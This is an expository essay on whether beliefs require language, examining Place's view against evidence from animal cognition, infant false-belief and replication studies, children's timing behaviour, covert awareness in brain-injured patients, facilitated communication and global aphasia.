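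Hurley thought an animal has reasons of its own if it can combine different means with different ends and can make mistakes. The first requirement isn't enough. A thermostat can switch the heating on or off to keep a room at the same temperature, but nothing about the thermostat itself makes it wrong about how to reach one temperature rather than right about how to reach another. She thought animals can be wrong because they control their behaviour in more complicated ways, and because evolution has given their abilities functions they can fail to perform.

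Someone might object that when the monkey fails with the trees, it is correctly following a narrower rule that applies only to monkeys, and so isn't making a mistake. Hurley admitted she had no decisive answer, but pointed out that the same problem arises for people. If a man reasons correctly about who outranks whom but badly about trees, we can't tell from his behaviour alone whether he has made a mistake or is following a narrower rule.

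Her position avoids the choice Davidson seemed to force on us between attributing a large system of beliefs about trees to the dog and attributing none. It also means we should be careful about what we infer from a successful experiment. Ruth can use what she knows about the 7.20 to catch another train, warn a neighbour or complain to the railway, but a rat that knows pressing brings pellets may be able to use that knowledge only when it is near the lever.

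### What the experiments can replace

Place's two checks were on what an adult had learned from other people and what she would say about it. An experimenter studying a chimpanzee can replace the first check by controlling the evidence. She knows that the animal has heard a rattle and seen a stone because she arranged both. The animal's choices can partly replace the second check. They can also show things that an answer might not, such as whether a familiar act still depends on the want that used to explain it.

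But an adult human can answer a question that nobody prepared for, and her answer may tell us how she would use a belief in situations she has never met. With an animal, an experimenter has to design a new test for each possibility, which also limits how precisely we can describe what the animal believes. When a chimpanzee abandons a container after seeing the stone, it may think that the stone made the noise, or only that the container is no longer likely to contain food. Further tests might distinguish these, for example by varying whether the stone was heavy enough to make that noise.

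Sucrose is table sugar, but someone who doesn't know this might refuse a sweet labelled "sucrose" and accept the same sweet labelled "table sugar". We can explain her choices by saying that she wants table sugar and doesn't want sucrose. No experiment could find this kind of difference in a rat that can identify the pellet only by its look, smell and taste.

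## Infants and children who are learning to speak

Most children can say what they want by the age of two, but they acquire the skills in Place's first condition gradually. A girl of eighteen months may ask for milk and fetch her shoes when told to, but be unable to say what she will do after her nap. Place counted such children among the hardest cases for his view. He wrote that until a child has mastered these skills, we can't be entirely sure that describing her as knowing or intending something implies everything it would imply about an adult.

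A child can learn even a single word gradually. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that children can show in their speech that they distinguish "know" from "think" at about four or five. But when Zimmer and her colleagues tracked the eyes of 199 toddlers aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months, even the younger ones told the two verbs apart, favouring "know", which signals that the speaker is certain. They apparently grasped part of the difference well before they could have explained it.

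### Rewards on a timer

Skinner's distinction between rule-governed and contingency-shaped behaviour suggests a way to look for the effects of learning to talk. A young infant can't understand a rule, so only past consequences can have shaped what it does, whereas a schoolchild can state a rule and follow it. Lowe, Beasty and Bentall, psychologists at Bangor in Wales, used a fixed-interval schedule to look for this change between infancy and school age.

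*Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* explains that on such a schedule, a clock runs for a set time, say 60 seconds, with no signal of how much has passed. Pressing the lever has no effect until the time is up. The next press then brings the reward and restarts the clock, so one well-timed press is enough for each reward. After a few hours, animals of most species tend to press faster and faster as the interval goes by, often after a long pause following each reward. Adult humans usually either press fast the whole time or wait and press only once or twice when they think the reward is due.

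In 1983 Lowe, Beasty and Bentall reported that two infants under a year old, who touched a cylinder for food or music, behaved like the animals. In *The Role of Verbal Behavior in Human Learning* (1985), Bentall, Lowe and Beasty compared four age groups on intervals of 10 to 70 seconds. The infants again paused after each reward and responded faster and faster until the next one. The length of their pauses and their rate of responding also varied with the interval, as animals' do. Children aged 5 to 6½ and 7½ to 9 responded at either a low or a high rate, like adults. Those aged 2½ to 4 showed some features of both the infants' pattern and the older children's.

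The older children who responded at a low rate said the reward depended on time, and some occasionally counted out the interval before responding. Bentall and colleagues took the results as support for the idea that learning to talk greatly changes how people respond to rewards, and may explain many differences between human and animal learning.

### Whether speech made the difference

A six-year-old differs from a baby in many ways besides being able to talk. She remembers more, can wait longer, and has played many games that adults set up. Any of these differences could have changed how she responds to a hidden clock. Comparing age groups can't separate their effects from the effect of speech, because they all develop over the same years.

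The results from children between 2½ and 4 don't settle the matter either. These children could talk, so if talking were enough, they should have responded like the older ones. Bentall's doctoral thesis, *Verbal control of human operant behaviour* (1983), offers an explanation based on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children learn to speak to other people before they learn to direct themselves with words. Bentall concluded that words only weakly control children's behaviour between the ages of about two and five. This fits the results, but a gradual improvement in memory or patience would also produce intermediate results at this age.

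Differences between children of the same age are better evidence. Some six-year-olds responded at a low rate and others at a high rate, and the low-rate children were the ones who talked about time. General development can't easily explain that, because the children were equally old. Counting is stronger evidence still, because a child who counts to thirty under her breath before she responds is using words to time herself. Without number words, she would have to do it some other way.

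But noticing that the rewards come at regular intervals might lead a child both to say so and to wait. The saying and the waiting would then have a common cause, as with Ruth and the cancelled train. Giving children the words is a stronger test. Bentall's thesis also studied how instructions, including ones children gave themselves, affected the responding of children between 2½ and nine. This is closer to changing the words without changing the child's age, though an instruction such as "wait" also gives the child information about how the apparatus works.

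Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, had adults respond on various reward schedules, with or without a second task to do at the same time. They responded much as animals do when they had the second task, but often didn't when they had only the schedule, so growing up doesn't abolish the animal pattern. Perhaps the second task kept them from talking to themselves about the schedule, but it may also have used up attention they needed to work out the schedule in any other way. Comparing the effects of two equally difficult second tasks, only one of which occupied speech, would help to distinguish these explanations.

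So some children probably wait because of what they tell themselves, and they would meet all three of Place's conditions. The evidence that speech produced the whole change between infancy and the age of five is much weaker. These experiments also don't show that the infants lacked beliefs. The infants behaved like animals, but that doesn't rule out beliefs, since even a rat will press a lever less once it has learned that the pellets make it ill. An infant that pauses and then speeds up may well be expecting the music.

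### What infants expect

Other evidence that infants have expectations comes from where they look. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), researchers followed infants' gaze just before a hidden object came into view. The 18-month-olds looked more towards the object's location than towards the empty one, even when an onlooker had a false belief about where the object was. The nine-month-olds didn't look consistently at either location, but their pupil responses suggested that they remembered the object as being where the onlooker believed it was. If so, another person's view can affect what an infant expects before the infant can think of that view as someone else's.

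Having a belief is different from attributing one to someone else. An infant that expects a ball to be in the box has a belief about the ball. If it also expects its mother to look in the basket because she thinks the ball is there, it has a belief about her belief. Place's first condition concerns only who can have beliefs, so an infant that fails every test of whether it understands other people's beliefs may still have many of its own. Passing such a test would matter more for Place, since an infant that has a belief about its mother's belief has at least one belief.

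In the traditional test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the doll will look for it. Children usually begin to answer correctly at about age four.

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published a version for 15-month-olds that needed no words. The infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box near a yellow one. The toy then moved to the yellow box, with or without her seeing it, and she reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at things they didn't expect. They looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, if she had missed the move, and when she reached into the green one if she had seen it. In another version, she saw the toy go into the yellow box but didn't see it return to the green one, and the infants seemed to expect her to reach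 into the yellow one. So they weren't just expecting her to go back to the first hiding place, or to wherever the toy was.

Three-year-olds get the question about the doll wrong, which is odd if 15-month-olds understand false beliefs. Scott and Baillargeon (2017) argued that young children do understand false beliefs, but that the traditional test demands too much of them in other ways. For instance, a child has to choose an answer while knowing where the marble really is.

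*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) collects several simpler explanations of the infants' success. They may have learned that people go to where they last saw a thing, which is a rule about behaviour, not beliefs. Krupenye and colleagues faced the same difficulty with apes. Another proposal is that infants "register" what someone has seen without representing it as a belief. Registration would let an infant keep track of where the woman last saw the toy, but not of how her belief connects with her other mental states. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that toddlers first understand mistaken people practically, by responding to them directly, and can't judge that a belief misrepresents the world until preschool age.

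The rule that people look for things where they last saw them predicts where someone will go, but it is less useful for predicting whom an infant will like. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers saw someone who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, while two others looked on. The toys then changed places, and one onlooker opened the box that now held the wanted toy while the other opened the second box. The toddlers' preferences between the onlookers depended on what the onlookers could have believed about the boxes, not just on who had produced the toy. This is some of the better evidence that toddlers take account of beliefs, though they could perhaps have responded this way by registering only what each onlooker had seen.

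### Repeating the infant studies

Researchers have since had trouble replicating the results of many of the wordless tests. Several teams could not reproduce the finding that toddlers look in advance to where a mistaken person will go, and some failed even with adults. Krupenye and colleagues used a test of this type with apes, so their results also warrant more caution now. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to Baillargeon and two other defenders of the early findings, agreed with some of their arguments but concluded that it remained "very much an open question" whether infants have a rich understanding of minds. Schuwerk and Rakoczy, in *Social Interaction in Infancy* (2021), also thought it unclear when this understanding begins.

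The disagreement led researchers on both sides to run a study together through ManyBabies, a collaboration in which laboratories around the world pool their data. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, including Baillargeon, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). They began with something more basic than false belief, whether people look ahead differently when a character knows where something is than when it doesn't. In pilot studies, both toddlers and adults had looked ahead to where a character's goal would take it. In the main study, the adults' looks also differed with the character's knowledge as predicted, but the toddlers' looks did not.

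This doesn't refute Onishi and Baillargeon, because the toddlers saw a character who either knew or didn't know, never one who had a false belief, and the researchers measured where toddlers looked before the outcome, not how long they looked at it. But it would be strange if infants understood that people can be wrong and toddlers didn't understand that people can fail to know. The task worked with adults, so it can detect the difference in people who reliably show it. Schuwerk and colleagues couldn't tell whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or just didn't show it in where they looked. Testing more toddlers may not settle this. After ten years of ManyBabies studies, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reported in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that larger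 samples can't remove.

At present, we have reasonable grounds for thinking that infants expect things, but much weaker grounds for thinking that they attribute beliefs. Place's later position is consistent with both conclusions. If the findings of Onishi and Baillargeon or Woo hold up, and the infants in those studies really are attributing beliefs, his refusal to say that a creature without speech believes anything would be very hard to defend.

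### Goals without beliefs

Infants might be able to understand much of what people do without thinking about beliefs. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight, which they had never seen it do. They seemed to find the jump odd now that there was nothing to jump over.

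Adults tend to say that the small circle in the film wants to reach the large one and thinks it can't get through the rectangle. Csibra and Gergely thought that an infant could understand the film using only the action, the place where it ends, the obstacle, and the principle that an action makes sense if it is the best available way to reach its end in the circumstances. Jumping is the shortest route when the rectangle is there, and a straight line is the shortest when it isn't.

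Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's state of mind beforehand. They call the first kind of explanation teleological and suggest that infants use it before they can use the second. A teleological explanation refers only to the real world as the infant sees it, so the infant doesn't have to represent anyone else's view.

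This method fails when somebody makes a mistake. If a man goes to an empty cupboard for biscuits, the cupboard's actual contents can't explain why he went there. Csibra and Gergely propose that children then extend the method by imagining a world in which the biscuits are in the cupboard and attributing it to the man as his belief. Csibra and Gergely compare this to mathematicians introducing imaginary numbers so that negative numbers could have square roots. The simpler method still works when people act on true beliefs, which they do most of the time.

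Csibra and Gergely admitted that the infants in their experiments might have been attributing desires to the circle. They suggested testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with false-belief questions. If explaining behaviour by goals is a separate ability, these children should do well with the jumping circle, but nobody had yet run this test. In other experiments, infants responded the same way after researchers removed the cues that made the circle look alive. This counts against the idea that infants take the circle for a little person with intentions.

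Csibra and Gergely described how infants explain the behaviour of others, but we can use the same method to explain the behaviour of infants. If a baby crawls around a chair to reach a ball, we need to mention only the ball and the chair. Place would have accepted this explanation, because it describes what the baby's behaviour is directed at without quoting anyone. If the baby's brother has hidden the ball and the baby crawls to where it was before, we also need to mention where the baby takes the ball to be, as we did with the dog barking up the wrong tree.

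### The charge of circularity

Place's paper was mainly about another problem case, speech itself. He accepted that beliefs and wants can explain a particular remark. For example, Ruth told her husband about the cancelled train because she wanted him to know when she was leaving. But Place thought that beliefs and wants could not explain why people say things in general.

1. Suppose that we explain what people say, in general, by what they believe and intend.
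2. To believe or intend something is, at least in part, to be disposed to say it.
3. So the explanation accounts for what people say by what they are disposed to say.

Place called this viciously circular. He did not think the circularity mattered for most practical purposes, since we can explain one of Ruth's remarks by others she would make. But it matters if we want to know how anyone becomes able to make remarks.

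Place also argued that a child couldn't learn her first language from the rules in a grammar book, because she would already have to know the language to understand the book. Linguists may answer that they mean rules nobody has stated. Place replied that they would then have to explain what it is to follow a rule that nobody has stated and that perhaps nobody could state. He thought they had wrongly assumed that language must follow either laws of nature or man-made rules, and had settled on rules because people make mistakes in speaking while laws of nature have no exceptions. But a good tennis player also makes mistakes, and she needn't be breaking an instruction when she does. Place thought learning to talk was much more like learning tennis. The main difference is that whether a shot is good depends on the physics of ball and racquet, while whether a word is right depends on custom.

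Place thought the philosopher David Lewis's theory of custom was nearly right. Lewis held that English speakers call dogs "dogs" because they believe that other English speakers do, which gives each of them a motive to continue. Nobody has to have stated a rule. But the theory depends on what speakers believe and want, and Place held that speakers can have such beliefs and wants only if they could state them. Grice's theory of meaning met the same objection. It holds, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in her hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

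Place's argument depends on its second step, which comes from the quotation account. If believing something is standing in a relation to a set of possibilities, as Stalnaker thought, or storing an inner sentence, as Fodor thought, a creature could have beliefs before it could speak, and we could explain its first words by those beliefs without making the explanation circular. The argument therefore gives no independent reason to reject Grice's or Lewis's theory. Someone who finds their theories convincing could instead conclude that the quotation account is wrong.

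The circle is a greater threat to philosophers who agree with Place that belief depends on language. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that the beliefs of people who speak a language depend partly on what its sentences mean, so he can't explain those meanings by the same beliefs. He admits that circularity threatens his view, but he starts from what people perceive and are disposed to do, as well as from the sentences of their community.

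### Knowledge that nobody can state

Chomsky proposed instead that children know a grammar without being able to state it. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), he complained that Skinner left out what speakers contribute, which comes from inborn structure and maturation as well as past experience. Every normal child quickly acquires a complicated grammar, which Chomsky took as a sign that humans are specially built to do so. A three-year-old who says "goed" has probably not copied it from her parents, and nobody has told her to add "-ed" to verbs. She seems to be applying a pattern she has worked out.

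Place would have said that she has a habit, and that calling it a rule is a metaphor. But the two men disagreed less than this suggests. Place agreed that we should look to the brain to explain what human language users in general can and can't do. He wanted Skinner's approach for narrower questions, such as why one person has a peculiar turn of phrase or why she made a certain remark. If "knowledge of grammar" names some structure in the brain, using it to explain speech isn't circular, because the child doesn't have to be able to say what she knows. But that makes it unlike Ruth's knowledge of the timetable, so Place could fairly ask why we should call it knowledge.

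Chomsky also doubted that Skinner had avoided the mental vocabulary that Place wanted to do without. Skinner held that when a man says "Dutch" in front of a painting, "extremely subtle properties" of the picture control his response. But the man might have said instead that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner would have to say that a different property controlled each response, and we could identify it only after the man had spoken. Chomsky thought this was a disguised return to talking about minds. If he was right, Place needed a better alternative than Skinner's, whether or not Grice's theory is circular.

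Fodor started from the same point about the grammar book but drew the opposite conclusion. To learn the word "dog", he argued, a child has to form a hypothesis about which things the word applies to. She can't represent that hypothesis in English, which she doesn't know yet, so she must have an inner language that she never had to learn. Fodor argued that she doesn't need rules written in a further language to understand the inner one, because her brain is built to run on it, much as a computer is built to run its machine code.

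If learning a word means forming a hypothesis with concepts one already has, as Fodor's theory holds, the child must have been born with the means to represent everything she will ever learn a simple word for, which is a lot to assume. Place's tennis player suggests a less demanding possibility, that some learning is practice and doesn't involve testing hypotheses. But Fodor's theory is not circular, because it explains an ability to speak by something that isn't speech.

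### A hiss and a wave of the hand

Bennett tried to show how intentions could come before language. In his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*, he imagined a tribe whose members have no language. One of them hisses and moves his hand in a wavy line to make another believe there is a snake nearby. If this works and the others adopt the gesture, it can go on meaning "snake" even when it no longer looks or sounds like one. Bennett thought we could find out what the members of the tribe believed and intended by watching them, as we can with the dog. He held that no adequate explanation of language could leave out speakers' intentions, and that science had no good reason to avoid them.

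If we reject the quotation account, the story isn't circular, but it does assume a lot. On Grice's theory, the man who hisses must want the other to believe something and to recognise what he is trying to do. These are thoughts about thoughts, and Bennett himself suspected that people can express such thoughts only because they have words like "believe". If people also needed those words to have such thoughts, Grice's theory would be circular even without Place's view of belief.

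If the infant studies show that 15-month-olds can work out what a woman falsely believes about a slice of watermelon, then children may begin to talk with the sort of intentions that Grice described. If infants only follow other people's goals, it is harder to see how they could. Csibra and Gergely pointed out that someone who explains actions purely by goals and obstacles can influence other people only by changing the physical situation, for example by getting in their way. She can't try to inform them or plead with them, because that requires thinking of them as having minds that she can change.

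A child may not need the intentions Grice described to say her first words. A one-year-old who says "milk" may want milk and have learned that the word brings it, much as a rat learns that pressing a lever brings pellets. Place could have explained her first requests this way on his later view of wanting and expecting, without assuming that she could already talk. Even on the quotation account, he could then have explained some of what she learned next by what she could already say.

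## Adults who cannot speak or understand speech

Place's first condition excludes some adults as well as infants. These adults have little or no language and what he called "severe mental subnormality", then a standard term in Britain. An intellectual disability alone doesn't put someone in this group. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome appear to have close to typical language, so Place's two objections would not apply to them.

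Observers can also easily put someone in the group by mistake. Suppose a nurse asks four people whether they are cold, and none of them speaks. One woman has never learned a language. A man spoke English until a stroke destroyed his ability to use it. Another woman still has her language and understands every word, but is too badly paralysed to reply. A young man types "yes" while a helper steadies his hand, but the helper is unknowingly choosing the letters, so nobody can tell from the typing whether he has any language.

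### Answering by imagining

*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman in 2006. Five months after a severe brain injury, she was still in a vegetative state, in which people may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. Each request increased the blood flow to particular regions of her brain, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

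The word "tennis" might have set off this response without her deciding to do anything. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported a better test, in which patients could answer questions by choosing what to imagine. According to *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, five of 54 patients could change their brain activity on request, and one of the five used the two kinds of imagining to answer yes or no. An automatic reaction to a word would not easily explain his answers, because they depended on which scene he chose to imagine.

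This man could understand questions, answer them and follow instructions, which are most of the skills in Place's first condition. He had no way to make a request or announce an intention, but only because the researchers had limited him to two answers. He also met the second condition, since he would have said "yes" if he could have moved his mouth.

The man in the scanner couldn't speak, but he answered as soon as somebody gave him another way to do it. Paralysis can stop a person from showing a disposition to speak without removing it, just as a glass wrapped in thick padding is still brittle even though it won't break when someone drops it. Crediting Freud's patient with an unconscious wish is different, because she could speak but didn't know why she kept running to the table.

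In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues looked for more such people among 353 adults at six centres. Staff first tested at the bedside whether each person responded to commands. They then asked the person to do something such as imagine opening and closing a hand, and recorded brain activity with a scanner, electrodes on the scalp or both. Of the 241 people who had not responded at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands in the second test. Of the 112 who had responded, only 43 (38 per cent) did so.

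The test missed more than 60 per cent of the people who were known to understand commands. If it missed the same share of the unresponsive patients, about 156 of the 241 (65 per cent) could follow commands. That is only a rough guess, because the two groups had different injuries and the patients were not a representative sample. The proportion of unresponsive patients who passed also ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patient. But a patient who fails the test may still understand what people say to her, because the test requires several minutes of concentration and even some healthy volunteers fail it.

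None of this counts against the first condition, because patients who pass the test understand language. Someone's silence does not show that there is nothing she would say if she could speak.

### Words that came from the helper

People can also credit someone with words that aren't hers. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. Around 1990, many people with autism who had barely spoken seemed to produce whole sentences this way. Staff at the O. D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State took up the method in 1991 and wanted to prove that it worked.

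*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of facilitated communication (FC), describes the experiment that Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published in 1993. The researchers chose 12 people with autism, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a helper's support. The nine helpers believed firmly in the method. All 12 participants typed that they agreed to take part, but the researchers also asked parents, guardians or a committee for permission because they didn't yet know who was doing the typing.

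The participants had to name or describe pictures of everyday objects. Sometimes only the participant saw the picture, and typed either with the helper's support or without any physical contact. At other times the participant and the helper each saw a picture, which might be the same or different, and neither could see the other's. Over 180 trials, the participants never gave a clearly correct answer to a picture that only they had seen. Some of the typing was unintelligible, some was real words unrelated to the picture, and some correctly named the picture that the helper had seen.

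The helpers were controlling the typing. Someone shown a cup would type "hat" when only her helper had seen a hat. Defenders of the method say that people with autism struggle to find words under pressure. That could explain why she might type nothing or a wrong word, but not why she would type the word for what only her helper had seen. All the signs are that the helpers didn't know they were controlling the typing, and the results devastated them.

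A report of what a participant "said" would have quoted the helper, although anyone who read the typed sentences would have thought that the participants met Place's first two conditions. Place objected that attributing beliefs to a dog means inventing a speaker, and people had done the same with these participants.

The experiment shows only that the typing was no evidence of what the participants knew. They may still have had beliefs and understood language, and a woman who saw a cup may have known what it was. People who type or point without anyone touching them can pass a test like this one, and so can a method that keeps the interpreter from supplying the answer. Bodien and colleagues, for example, had computers decide whether a patient's brain had responded.

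### Reasoning after losing grammar

People who have lost their language are a more serious problem for Place. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and people with its most severe form, global aphasia, have great difficulty speaking and understanding speech. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal published a study of S.A., a retired police officer with extensive damage to the left side of his brain. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams 2020) reports that he showed no sign of being able to express a proposition in speech or writing, and that he couldn't match sentences to pictures or judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

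Varley and Siegal tested S.A.'s reasoning about causes with picture cards. One card showed a car that had crashed into a tree, and he had to point to the likely cause from a choice of an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. In a standard part of an intelligence test, he also arranged pictures into a sensible story and scored at the 84th percentile.

They then tested whether he understood that other people can be mistaken. For example, they showed him a pillbox that contained buttons and asked either what someone else would think was in it or what was really in it. He had first learned to tell the two questions apart using a bag of balls. He guessed how many balls were in the bag, with a card showing a thought bubble and the word "think", and then counted them, with a card showing the word "really". S.A. made some mistakes but did well above chance. Varley, Siegal and another colleague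 also tested M.R., a man with similar difficulties, who got all five such questions right.

The natural explanation for S.A.'s pointing to the drink is that he thinks the driver was drunk. This intensional explanation seems correct, although S.A. couldn't have put it into a sentence. Place later conceded that creatures without speech can want and expect things, but that doesn't cover this case. S.A. has a view about why something happened, rather than an expectation that something will happen, and such a view is much closer to what Place meant by a belief.

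Place could reply that pointing at a card in answer to "Why?" is a way of making an assertion. That seems reasonable, but it greatly weakens the first condition, which would then require only some way of answering questions, not command of a language. The weaker condition would still exclude dogs, which don't answer questions, but Place would need a new argument for it, since his own depended on quoting what the believer would put into words.

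### How much language they had left

S.A. still understood many single words. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested him again with two other men, S.O. and P.R. Each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. They also heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man. But on this test they scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, no better than guessing.

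The men had no such trouble with arithmetic, where swapping the parts of an expression can also change its meaning. They could tell 7 − 2 from 2 − 7, and P.R. could work out 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). They could also get different results from the same string of numbers by adding brackets in different places. So they could still use the kind of structure they had lost in English. But written arithmetic is also a system of symbols, which they had learned at school, so this doesn't show that they could reason without any symbols.

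Some researchers think that such patients have too much language left to settle the question. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that people who have mainly lost grammar may still be able to talk to themselves silently. It suggests that the best test would be people who can't produce any meaningful language and often can't match even single words to pictures, as can happen in severe Wernicke's aphasia. In its studies, people with severe loss of grammar reasoned relatively well, while those with this deeper loss did worse.

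Inner speech could have helped S.A., but it would have lacked grammar. He couldn't tell from a sentence who killed whom, so telling himself a sentence about what somebody else believes would have been little help. He might have managed with a few key words and a mental picture, and the evidence doesn't rule this out.

Adams raises the related worry that S.A. may have understood Varley's questions by turning them into English in his head, in which case he was using language. Varley told Adams that it took gestures, drawings and other informal methods to get the questions across. Someone who could easily have understood them in English wouldn't have needed that help. Adams also points out that Varley and her colleagues had tested fewer than ten people, but one clear exception would be enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason in these ways without language.

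For the same reason, patients who fail are weaker evidence. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on 14 people whose language was gradually deteriorating. They did worse than healthy people at judging whether silent films about mistaken beliefs had ended correctly, and those who were worse at repeating sentences tended to do worse on the films. They may have needed grammar to follow the films, but the disease may also have damaged other abilities as it spread, and their scores on the films were also related to attention and memory.

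Brain scans of healthy people provide evidence that doesn't depend on how much language a patient has left. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that responds to words and sentences whether people hear, read or produce them. This network is largely inactive when people do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, though it should be active if they reasoned in English. Fedorenko and colleagues know of no kind of thinking that requires the network, but they allow that someone may yet find one.

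Abstract logical reasoning did not rely on the language network, according to Dolan (2026) in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*. Logic is perhaps where language seems most necessary, since textbooks present arguments as lists of sentences. In the study Dolan summarises, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults and, as MIT's *Separating logic and language* explains, also tested two people who had had strokes.

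Even if the language network had been active, that would not have shown that language was required. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a study in which S.A. and P.R. also took part, found that the network responds when people interpret pictured events but is not needed to understand them. Healthy people's language areas may respond to such pictures because people tend to describe what they see, even when they could understand it without doing so.

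The aphasia studies count against the idea that S.A. was thinking in English, but they don't show what he was thinking in. Adams takes them as evidence for Fodor's theory that we think in inner sentences, and they fit that theory, since a code that isn't English could survive the loss of English. They fit Stalnaker's view equally well, because he defined belief without mentioning sentences of any kind.

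### Saying things with tokens and paper

Two further experiments bear on the circularity that Place found in Grice's theory of meaning. In the first, S.T., a man with global aphasia, played a game with a partner on a board of nine squares. One player knew where both tokens had to end up, and could tell the other only by moving his own token. S.T. succeeded 80 per cent of the time when he was giving the message and 79 per cent when he was receiving it. Nobody had taught the players a code, so he had to work out how his partner would interpret his moves. He seems to have had the kind of intention that Grice said speakers have, after he had lost most of his language.

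In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack taught people with global aphasia to use paper shapes as words. The first words were "same" and "different", placed between objects such as a fork and a spoon, and patients typically took about a month to learn them. Five of the seven patients also learned a symbol for "not". They could eventually make and understand sentences of three symbols, such as "Andrea stir water", with 80 per cent accuracy.

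After the training, a patient could assert that Andrea was stirring the water, so he met the first condition to that extent. But these patients could already sort pictures into living and non-living things, or plants that people can eat and plants that they can't. A man who watched Andrea stir the water presumably had a belief about it even before he learned to lay out three pieces of paper, and the training seems to have given him a way to express it.

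### Whether they needed language in the first place

All these patients had once been able to talk. The BPS Research Digest pointed out in its report on the arithmetic study that the men had not had brain damage from birth, so people might still need language to learn mathematics. Varley and Siegal had suggested in 2000 that grammar might play a vital part in setting up our ways of thinking, which could then carry on without it.

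This reply might support the idea that infants and dogs can't have beliefs, but it doesn't defend the quotation account, which was Place's reason for thinking so. S.A. was solving new problems about pictures of a crash, and he would not have said anything about them in a sentence. If we quote what he would have said before his illness, we are again quoting an imaginary speaker. So the first condition might be true of how people come to have beliefs, but S.A. is good evidence against it as a claim about what believers can do now.

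Fedorenko and colleagues also discuss whether language is needed earlier in life. Some findings suggest that it helps. Children can solve some problems about relations between things after learning a word such as "same", and some researchers have reported that practice with sentences like "she thinks that it's in the box" helps children pass false-belief tests. But in children as young as four, the language network already seems to be separate from the areas used for reasoning.

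The most relevant evidence comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language, some of whom spend years with little or no exposure to any language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this does real harm, partly because people learn so much about the world through language, and that some kinds of reasoning develop late. But people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world.

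That is a strong reason to doubt that every believer must first have learned a language. It isn't conclusive, because many deaf children invent gestures to ask for things or describe what happened at home, and Place might have counted these as a simple language. We also can't infer much from it about people with a profound intellectual disability. A deaf child who has no language usually lacks only the chance to learn one. If someone's brain has prevented her from learning the language people used around her every day, it may have prevented her from learning other things as well.

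### A woman who cries by the door

Suppose Ellen is forty and has a profound intellectual disability. She has never spoken, and the only word she seems to recognise is her own name. On most afternoons she goes to the back door and cries. Her carer, Marie, says Ellen wants to go into the garden. Ellen can't confirm this, so Marie has to rely on what Ellen does, what usually calms her and what has happened on other days.

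Even in 1981, Place could have accepted Marie's remark as a description of what would satisfy Ellen, so Marie can test her guess by finding out what does satisfy her. Perhaps Ellen only wants to get away from the television, or wants company. Marie could turn off the television one day, sit with Ellen the next, and open the door on another, then repeat these steps in a different order over several weeks.

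But what ends someone's distress is not always what she wanted. If Ellen has toothache, a painkiller may stop her crying even if she didn't want one. We would have better evidence that she wanted to be in the garden if she tried different ways of getting there, such as pulling Marie towards the door or going round through the kitchen when the back door was locked, and then lost interest after an hour outside. Bennett looked for this pattern in animals, and Ellen's loss of interest resembles the test in which rats stopped working for pellets they no longer wanted.

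Marie may also see what she hopes to see. She has known Ellen for years and may read her face very well, but the helpers at the O. D. Heck Center were experienced and devoted too. A colleague can check Marie's judgement by hiding the answer from her, as the experimenters did there. The colleague could film Ellen's face as she tastes either orange juice, which she reliably reaches for when she has a choice, or apple juice, which she pushes away. Marie would then watch 20 films, without seeing the glass, and say which juice Ellen was drinking. If Marie were guessing, she would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50.

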